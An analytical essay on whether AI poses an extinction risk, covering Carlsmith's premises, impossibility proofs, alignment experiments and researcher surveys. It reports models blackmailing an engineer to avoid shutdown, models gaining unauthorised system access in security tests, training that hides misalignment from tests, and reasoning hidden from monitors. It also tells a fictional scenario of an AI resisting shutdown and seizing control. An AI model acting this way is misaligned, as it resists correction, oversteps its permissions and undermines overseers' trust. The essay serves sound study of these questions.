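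The story also shows a good use for authority. Gowers began reading partly because he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him. Yudkowsky, looking for someone to talk to in 2024, had asked for a well-known scientist who would press for an explanation of why "credible people like Hinton" were worried. In both cases somebody's standing was a reason to look at the argument, which is compatible with *Argument Screens Off Authority* and with a good deal of epistemic modesty. The layers also give a rough way to tell how much someone should still defer to experts. Someone who knows only the first objection has not assessed the argument, so the experts' opinions should still count for a lot. They should count for less with someone who has followed the exchange to the point where the specialists are stuck.

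Gowers's main objection in that conversation is a good example. He said that an AI would have to want things in order to want to kill everyone, and that it is not clear that it does. The standard reply is that a chess program beats people without having feelings about winning, so the danger requires only behaviour that reliably steers towards a result. A sceptic can answer that a chess program only moves pieces on a board, towards a goal its programmers chose. The other side can reply that companies now train AI agents to carry out long tasks on real computers, and that nobody writes down the aims these agents acquire in training. Anyone can follow the exchange this far, but going further requires knowing what training does to a network.

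## Which steps in the risk argument are questions for computer science

What training does to a network's goals is a technical question, but the argument for extinction risk also depends on several questions that are not technical. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) separates these questions by breaking the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and giving each one a probability. Joseph Carlsmith trained as a philosopher and wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research.

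The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand with reasonable accuracy what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Knowledge that bears on it |
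|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | Machine learning, economics |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Economics, machine learning |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Machine learning, some economics |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Political science, machine learning |
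| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Security studies, political science, machine learning |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Philosophy |

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the chance that all six premises hold is the product of these probabilities, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without changing the six figures.

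### The knowledge behind each premise

Machine learning researchers are the natural people to ask whether anyone can build an APS system, and their evidence has changed a great deal since 2021. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls that academic AI researchers used to avoid speculation because earlier generations had promised too much. He now finds it very hard to name a concrete task that they would confidently call out of reach. As an ordinary user, he had an AI train a language model from scratch with a single prompt, although the resulting model was poor. Carlsmith's premise also requires that the systems be affordable, which depends partly on the price of chips and electricity.

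The premise about incentives depends partly on computer science, though it sounds like pure economics. In the example Carlsmith uses to explain what he means by an incentive, people will buy tables but the only tables anyone can make are flammable, so there is an incentive to make flammable tables even though buyers would prefer safer ones. His main reason for doubting the premise is technical. He thought that collections of specialised programs might do most useful work without any of them planning or understanding power. An economist can't judge that without knowing how such programs perform.

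The alignment premise is the most technical of the six. Carlsmith expected a perfectly aligned APS system to be very hard to build because training does not give developers direct control over a network's objectives. He still gave the premise only a 40% probability, because a system can have flawed aims and never seek power in the situations it encounters, especially if people limit its abilities and monitor it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto narrower claims that researchers can test separately, such as whether some systems will distinguish training from use. The alignment premise is also partly commercial, because it requires a flawed system to look attractive to deploy, which depends on liability, regulation and how much risk competitors will accept.

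Carlsmith thought that, if the earlier premises held, AI failures would more likely than not cause a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He reasoned that many organisations would have the technology, some would be careless, and countries cooperate badly, as they have on climate change. He gave a 35% chance that failures this large would not happen, partly because he expected smaller accidents to give warning first and thought companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent large ones. People who study regulation or international agreements probably know more about this than people who train neural networks.

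Whether the damage could grow into a permanent loss of human power depends on how well armies, power grids and governments could withstand a capable opponent. Security specialists study such things, but they need some idea of what the opponent can do, and computer scientists have not agreed on one. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, that had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems design their own successors. Members' suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to making sure that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks some members were imagining a better hacker and theorem-prover that stays inside computers, others an AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow, and others an AI whose thinking nobody could understand. He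 is not sure that anyone has thought much about which of these is likely.

The last premise is a question for philosophy. Carlsmith thinks high intelligence is a bad reason to expect that a system would come to see what is right and create a good future after taking control. A program built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, as it gets more intelligent. He admits that he had not thought about this premise very much, but it has little effect on his total estimate. People who count any permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe can raise the premise's probability to 100%, and the total will still be about 5%.

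Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, complains that computer scientists are too absorbed in how AI works to place it in "a social and historical context". Intelligibberish's *A Georgia Tech Researcher Says AI Apocalypse Fears Are Misplaced* describes his review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk, which found many bold claims with little support. His complaint about computer scientists is fair for the premises about governments and companies. But Mueller also argues that AI systems do not act autonomously and that harmful output comes from flawed instructions or training data. These are claims about machine learning, and recent incidents count against them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, although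 nobody had told them to break into those systems. The company blames poor operational security, and also the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

### How much the alignment premise matters

Suppose two machine learning researchers accept all of Carlsmith's figures except the one for alignment. One replaces his 40% with 10% and gets a total risk of about 1.3%, while the other uses 80% and gets about 10%. Their technical disagreement changes the total eightfold, which is a good reason to care what alignment specialists think.

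Even a researcher certain of the alignment premise would get only about 13% from Carlsmith's other figures. Carlsmith gave 40% both to that premise and to the premise that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power, so changing either figure to 10% or 80% has the same effect on the total. A security specialist could therefore change the total as much as a machine learning researcher could. Getting a probability above one half from this argument requires pessimism about human institutions as well as about alignment.

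Progress since 2021 also affects the total. Someone who is now sure that companies can build APS systems and want to can set both of those probabilities to 100%, and the remaining four multiply to about 10%.

These calculations change one or two numbers and hold the rest fixed, which is unrealistic because if alignment is very hard, failures after deployment should also be more common and more serious. As an illustration, a pessimist who puts the chance that alignment is very hard at 80% might also raise the chance of a trillion-dollar failure to 80% and the chance that it leads to a permanent loss of power to 60%. The total would then be about 19%, nearly twice the total from changing the alignment figure alone.

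Carlsmith discusses a more general objection to multiplying premises, which Yudkowsky calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People find it hard to judge each premise as if all the earlier ones had come true. For example, someone might give two events a 40% chance each and multiply to get 16%, but if the second has an 80% chance once the first has happened, the right answer is 32%. People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower final probability. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, while twelve give 28%.

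The conclusion can also be true when one of the premises is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, and he would have added a percentage point or two.

To check whether the number of steps had affected his answer, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. This is weak reassurance because, as he says, he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. Estimating the conclusion directly, without steps, can hide how many separate things have to happen. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, which summarizes his argument better than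 the 5% that people usually quote.

### Two impossibility proofs

A mathematical proof would be the strongest contribution computer science could make to the debate, because anyone able to check it would not need to trust its author. Researchers have tried to prove that nobody could control a superintelligent machine and, separately, that nobody could build a human-like one by training.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) starts from Alan Turing's proof that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Computer scientists call the problem of determining this the halting problem.

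Suppose someone had a perfect harm-checker, which could determine whether running any program on any input would harm people. For any program T and input I, one could build a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T halts on I, because if T runs forever, the harmful part never runs. The harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible, so no perfect harm-checker can exist.

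The proof is correct, but it shows only that no single method can decide whether every program is harmful. People may still be able to establish whether a particular program is. Despite Turing's theorem, anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and then stops will finish. Another example is the "busy beavers" that Alfonseca and colleagues discuss, which are very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody had yet settled whether about 40 of the programs with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

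The result also depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment, which requires a controller to block every harmful program and allow all others. The theorem does not rule out a more cautious controller that blocks anything it cannot prove safe. Such a controller would never let a harmful program through, but it would stop many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that proofs of safety work only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering that they have not proved. The theorem also applies to phone apps, which people run every day without proof that they are safe.

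Iris van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024) that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could do it. If that is true, one worry about AI would largely disappear, at least for systems that learn from examples of human behaviour.

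Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out their proof and objects to it. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer with a supply of examples, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. The engineer needs to find a reasonably short program A that behaves acceptably more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

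Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of acceptable behaviours in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and ε is a small but meaningful margin. If a tenth of all behaviours are acceptable, for example, the program must choose an acceptable one noticeably more than a tenth of the time. This is a very low standard for human-like intelligence, so a proof that even meeting it is intractable would be impressive.

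The proof relies on another problem that theorists already know to be intractable. In that problem, a solver receives examples and must decide whether some short program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does meaningfully better than a coin toss, given a promise that one of the two is true. A method that could learn from any set of examples would solve this problem, so no such method can be practical.

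Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out that the engineer needs a method that learns from human behaviour, not one that can learn from any examples. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure; people playing chess make legal moves, for example. Photographs have structure too, in their regular patterns of light and shape. Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would show that no computer could practically learn to label those photographs, though neural networks have done this since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

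A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others, because a method that fails on arbitrary data can do very well on data that suits it. A proof could instead focus on human behaviour that is impossible to learn, such as messages encrypted with a secret random key, but failing to predict those would hardly count against an AI. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that learning human-like intelligence is impractical, not that he has proved it practical. His objection seems decisive against their proof as written.

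Even a sound proof would leave much of Carlsmith's argument intact, because an APS system does not have to think like a person. It only has to outperform the best people at certain powerful tasks. The same objection applies to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), which argues that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because minds and open-ended environments are too complex for the kinds of models that people can build, with or without computers. But human generals and scientists cannot predict such environments exactly either, and an AI would only need to do better than they do.

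A general reader could follow most of these objections once a specialist had explained them, but probably would not have found them alone. It took technical training to discover that the two theorems establish less than hoped. Since no theorem settles how hard alignment will be, the best available evidence comes from experiments on real models.

### What alignment training does to current models

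These experiments mainly test whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others, which researchers call generalisation. Generalisation matters because developers cannot safely test a system in the situation that worries them most. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". His plan begins by getting the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, but success there is reassuring only if it carries over to the dangerous ones.

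*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can happen. The work, done at Anthropic, followed a 2025 result in which models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples of this kind it fell to about 1%.

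The researchers then tried data that looked quite different from the tests. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice but didn't have to act itself. This worked as well as the largest set of examples resembling the tests, with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Fictional stories about well-behaved AIs helped too. In one experiment, combining them with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

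The training examples behind the drop to 1% closely resembled the tests. A specialist would notice this, but a newspaper could report the drop as proof that training works. Kutasov and colleagues found that this kind of direct training improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. They call it risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving much of it in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their methods may work less well on more capable models.

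*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company seven months later, is less encouraging. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, finds that alignment training often generalises poorly and that work on Claude's character frequently affects only a limited range of situations. The two reports are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that had carried over best. Lindsey adds that newer models are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading that reasoning may miss more.

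It is hard to judge a model by its alignment training alone. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they ought to behave, then gave both identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten problems such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This result supports the optimists, but the team deliberately chose problems that public tests could already measure, and a model that hides its aims from its testers is a harder case.

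Specialists who know these results still disagree about what they mean for more powerful systems. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks that current models are mostly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted as evhub, 2025). *Returning to ARC*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, gives one reason for such worry, which is that methods for preventing malicious behaviour probably stop working once people cannot recognise that behaviour even when somebody points it out. If all the methods depend on human judgement in this way, they may fail at about the same time, and combining them would give less protection than it seems to. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be for that to happen. A reader could reasonably raise or lower Carlsmith's 40% because of the 2026 experiments, but hardly to near zero or 100%.

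### Human choices in extinction scenarios

Carlsmith's argument covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He sets aside those in which AI gives power to the wrong people. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who left mathematical research for AI safety, offer a wider classification in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They sort every possible case in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill.

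Critch and Tsimerman use five categories, each illustrated with a story: killing that nobody intended, and killing intended by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, or by AI itself. A case counts as intentional even if nobody meant to kill everyone, for example if a government means to kill some people and a war then kills nearly everybody. The categories cover every possibility, and a case that fits more than one goes into the first one listed that fits.

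In the story about unintended killing, people gradually give robots legal rights, jobs and political office. Robots dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. Lawyers and economists could say more than computer scientists about whether any country would allow this. In the story about states, leaders program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and each retaliation sets off another until almost everyone is dead. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly disease after vaccinating its own staff. In the story about individuals, terrorists rehearse an attack on humanity in a simulated world until the plan has no flaws.

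Four of the five categories therefore don't require an AI that wants to kill anyone. Human choices matter even in the remaining story, in which a social media system decides to protect itself from being shut off. A robotics company lends it machines as a publicity stunt, and an employee of an AI company hands over the code of a much more powerful system for a bag of cash. After that system seizes control, a large minority of people choose to side with it.

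The stories show that solving the alignment problem would leave much undone. The drones in the story about states, for example, could be perfectly aligned, since they do exactly what their governments programmed them to do. But the number of categories doesn't measure probability, and someone could accept the whole scheme while believing that almost all the danger comes from AI with aims of its own. The stories also leave out the many points at which people might notice what was happening and stop it.

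## What surveys of AI researchers show

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in *MIT Technology Review*. His evidence was a poll of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society that gives the title to its most distinguished members. He asked 193 fellows when they expected superintelligence, meaning a mind far better than the best human minds at nearly everything. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% never expected it. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

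Six weeks later the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that experts were worried. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. An earlier survey, which Etzioni had criticised, did ask about danger, and more than half of the experts who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

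Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's question. "More than 25 years" meant any time after 2041, so an AI researcher who expected superintelligence in 2047 and gave it a 5% chance of ending humanity would have been in the 92.5%. But the earlier survey also had a weakness, because two of its four groups came from conferences on the theory of AI or on human-level AI, which attract people who already find the subject important. The two sides relied on different questions put to different people, so both sets of figures could be accurate.

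### Four ways of asking about extinction

The best-known figures now come from a much larger survey by AI Impacts, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In October 2023, the survey team invited about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part.

Nearly all respondents answered two kinds of question about catastrophe. The first asked them to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to assign probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second asked directly for the probability of extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three wordings of the second question, chosen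 at random.

| What respondents estimated | Number of answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |

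The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the most general wording, more than three times the median. A minority of researchers gave very high figures, which raised the mean. A journalist can therefore accurately write that AI researchers see a 5% chance of disaster, using the median, or a 16% chance, using the mean.

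The answers are also inconsistent. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable. Yet the median for the version about control was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but randomly drawn groups of this size should hold similar beliefs. The wording must have caused most of the difference, perhaps because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

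Asking people to divide 100% among five outcomes seems to have lowered the probability they gave the worst one, compared with asking about it alone. The mean was only 9%, although this question should, if anything, have drawn higher numbers than the direct ones, because it assumed that very powerful machines would exist and counted any extremely bad outcome.

Framing mattered even more for dates. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every human *task* by 2047 and every human *occupation* by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and her co-authors say they do not know why they are about 70 years apart. In another comparison, people who named the year in which such machines would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years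 away.

Grace and colleagues admit that effects like these are a reason to doubt that even the group's average answer is accurate. They also mention a more extreme case from other researchers, in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk that were nearly a million times lower when they were first shown the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers reacted the same way, their 5% estimate would be very weak evidence about the actual risk.

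### Katja Grace's reply to critics

Katja Grace, who has led the survey since its first wave in 2016, answered this and other criticisms in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She doubts that people who write 5% mean something tiny, because someone who thinks in whole percentages and believes the risk is one in a million would write 0% or 1%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across other small probabilities, give slightly higher answers than the rest. This is a good response to the suspicion that people were rounding up, but a weaker one to the possibility that many of them had no settled number in mind and would have accepted whatever scale they were offered.

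Another complaint was that only a handful of people had answered the questions about extinction. This is a misunderstanding of the 2023 survey, in which nearly all respondents saw one of three wordings. Only about a quarter saw the version with a 100-year limit, but the wordings were assigned at random, so each group is a fair sample of all respondents. The complaint is stronger against the 2022 survey, in which 149 people answered the most general wording.

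The response rate, about 15% in 2023, is a more serious matter. Grace argues that this is normal or better for such a survey, and cites an analysis that would predict about 10% for an invitation list of that length. But a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. If 47% of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, they made up only about 7% of the people invited, and the views of the roughly 85% who did not take part are unknown.

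Grace has some indirect evidence about the researchers who did not respond. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so few people could have joined or declined because of their views on extinction. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, which makes it unlikely that questions about extinction drove sceptics away. Some groups did respond less than others, but this would bias the results in different directions. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but they saw a higher risk.

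Her best evidence comes from the respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and they can hardly have taken part because of a long-standing fear of AI. This seems enough to show that people with such fears did not produce the headline figure. A milder bias is still possible, since people who consider AI momentous may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on its future, even if they have never read about extinction.

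Grace concedes that it is unclear what the respondents were imagining. The questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, and some respondents described disasters in which humanity survives in their written comments. She thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability they gave. A headline that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction therefore overstates their answers.

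The 2023 survey is also getting old. Its respondents had seen ChatGPT but none of the AI agents that now do days of skilled work on their own. Grace ran another wave in 2024 and described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but work published in 2026, including Kestin and Soares's, still uses the 2023 answers as its benchmark.

### Asking what worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Unlike a question about the probability of extinction, this let respondents name the danger themselves. Over 4,000 replied. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". According to Tech Brew (2025), the team thinks "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the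 wide range of views among researchers.

Grace lists several weaknesses in the UCL survey, including a response rate of 4%. Even with a perfect sample, the UCL survey would not contradict her own survey, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about something more likely, such as faked videos in an election.

The AI Impacts respondents seem to have felt much the same way. Asked about eleven possible harms over the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make weapons such as engineered viruses. Grace and her co-authors ranked the harms by how many people chose "extreme concern", and a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong came seventh. Etzioni could cite that ranking in support of his position, although Dafoe and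 Russell could still cite the 5% figure against him.

Some other answers are harder to reconcile. In 2023, 55% of respondents said people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. But 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. The survey also presented Russell's argument that a very capable AI would carry out people's requests literally, even when the result was not what they wanted. A small majority called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. They may have thought that the public was worried about the wrong risks, or that the risks worth worrying about could be dealt with later.

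### Do the least worried know the least?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines why researchers with similar training disagree so much, which the evidence above does not explain. P(doom) is slang for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, and 111 responded. Of the respondents, two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers.

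Participants rated their agreement with nine statements that Field had drawn from earlier interviews with AI researchers. Field found two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and want more caution.

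Many respondents presumably hold some beliefs from each of these clusters, rather than falling into two separate camps. Field links two beliefs if the correlation between them is at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Both answers make sense for someone who thinks the danger is real but smaller than headlines suggest.

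Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Field writes in the summary that only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 37% knew at least a little about it, so the 21% can't be right as stated. On either figure, most of the sample did not know an idea that safety researchers regard as basic. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

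The obvious interpretation is that ignorance lowers concern. Field leans towards this view and suggests that people who want to communicate about AI safety should begin by explaining its basic concepts. Kestin and Soares's survey gives this interpretation some support. In March 2026 Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk about the book at Harvard, and the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections in a conversation afterward. Eighty-nine audience members estimated the risk before and after. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten who considered themselves experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

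Hearing the case for AI risk can increase concern, at least briefly. But a persuasive speaker can move newcomers towards a false view as easily as a true one, and people who have just heard such a talk may feel some pressure to answer in line with it. Before the talk, the people who knew the subject well were no more worried than those who did not.

The causation could also run the other way, with concern leading people to learn the concepts. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from an AI safety fellowship at Cambridge. People usually apply for such a fellowship because they are already worried, and they learn terms like instrumental convergence there. A researcher who finds the whole idea far-fetched has no reason to learn these terms. Knowledge and belief can also be correlated whether or not a subject is sound. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are more likely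 to believe in it, just as people who know the vocabulary of epidemiology are more likely to worry about epidemics.

Sceptics could turn the argument round and say that ignorance causes concern, since the most concerned people in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts. Field explains this gap by saying that concerned researchers are thinking about future systems rather than the failings of present ones. That may be true, but anyone who accepts this excuse should be prepared to excuse gaps in the less concerned group's knowledge too.

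In the much larger AI Impacts survey, respondents who had hardly thought about the subject still gave a median of 5%, and those who had thought about it a great deal gave similar or somewhat higher figures. So familiarity seems to make only a modest difference among ordinary AI researchers. Most of the contrast in Field's survey may come from its few safety researchers. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

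Both readings are probably true to some extent, and both weaken an appeal to expertise. An engineer's dismissal of the risk is very little evidence against the main arguments if the engineer hasn't encountered them. But a safety researcher's agreement with those arguments is weaker evidence for them if only people who already agreed were likely to enter the field.

### Changing who gets the question

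Surveys of people who chose to work on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%. The question was not limited to AI. One attendee put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

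| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 524 machine learning authors, 2019 | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome from AI that outperforms people | 2% |
| 1,321 AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| 89 people at the Harvard talk, March 2026, before it began | Extinction or disempowerment from AI if companies proceed largely unimpeded | Between 40% and 60% |

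The groups answered different questions at different times, so the table exaggerates how much the estimates depend on who was asked. Even so, a range from 2% to about 50% is hard to explain by wording alone. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run predictions, gave a still lower median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100.

People's beliefs about the risk partly determine whether they work on AI safety or build AI. Someone who thinks AI has a 25% chance of ending human control has an excellent reason to work on preventing that, but such work would seem pointless to someone who thinks the chance is negligible. A student who expects AI to kill everyone may choose another career, leaving less worried students to build it and publish at the major conferences. Kestin and Soares mention this as a possible reason why AI researchers' estimates are too low. Nobody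 has a neutral sample, because people with no stake in the question mostly haven't studied it.

Selection effects can be harder to spot in a small study. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people they describe as leading researchers, from companies such as OpenAI and universities such as Stanford. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their concern was that AI systems could design better ones, which would design better ones in turn, until progress became too fast for people to follow. The academics were more sceptical about such explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies.

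The interviewers had looked for people who worked on the subject, so the 20 out of 25 may not be representative of AI researchers in general. Seven interviewees had written papers that came up in searches for phrases like "intelligence explosion". Eight came from conference workshops on topics such as self-improving models, and ten from personal contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. Five of the 25 "leading researchers" were doctoral students. The interviewers tried to balance the sample by including critics and asking participants to suggest people who disagreed with them. But researchers who dismiss the idea seldom write papers about it, and 157 of the 182 people invited were never interviewed.

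The interviews are still useful because they lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, which let people explain their reasons in a way that a questionnaire about percentages doesn't. They show what some well-informed people fear and why, but not how common the fear is. In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) writes that researchers at top AI companies worry about automating "one job above all others: their own". Only seven of the 25 interviewees worked at such a company when interviewed, and four more had done so in the past.

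The same caution applies to news about what researchers want done. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In the AI Impacts survey three years earlier, 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. If the two samples are alike, opinion has changed a great deal, which would be understandable after three years of rapid progress.

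The questions were different, however. Grace and her co-authors asked which speed would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, and did not offer stopping as an option. A survey that mainly reached people interested in AI risk could also find a majority for slowing down even if nobody had changed their mind. For comparison, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a national poll from October 2026. Whatever the exact share of researchers who want a slowdown, many members of the public agree with them.

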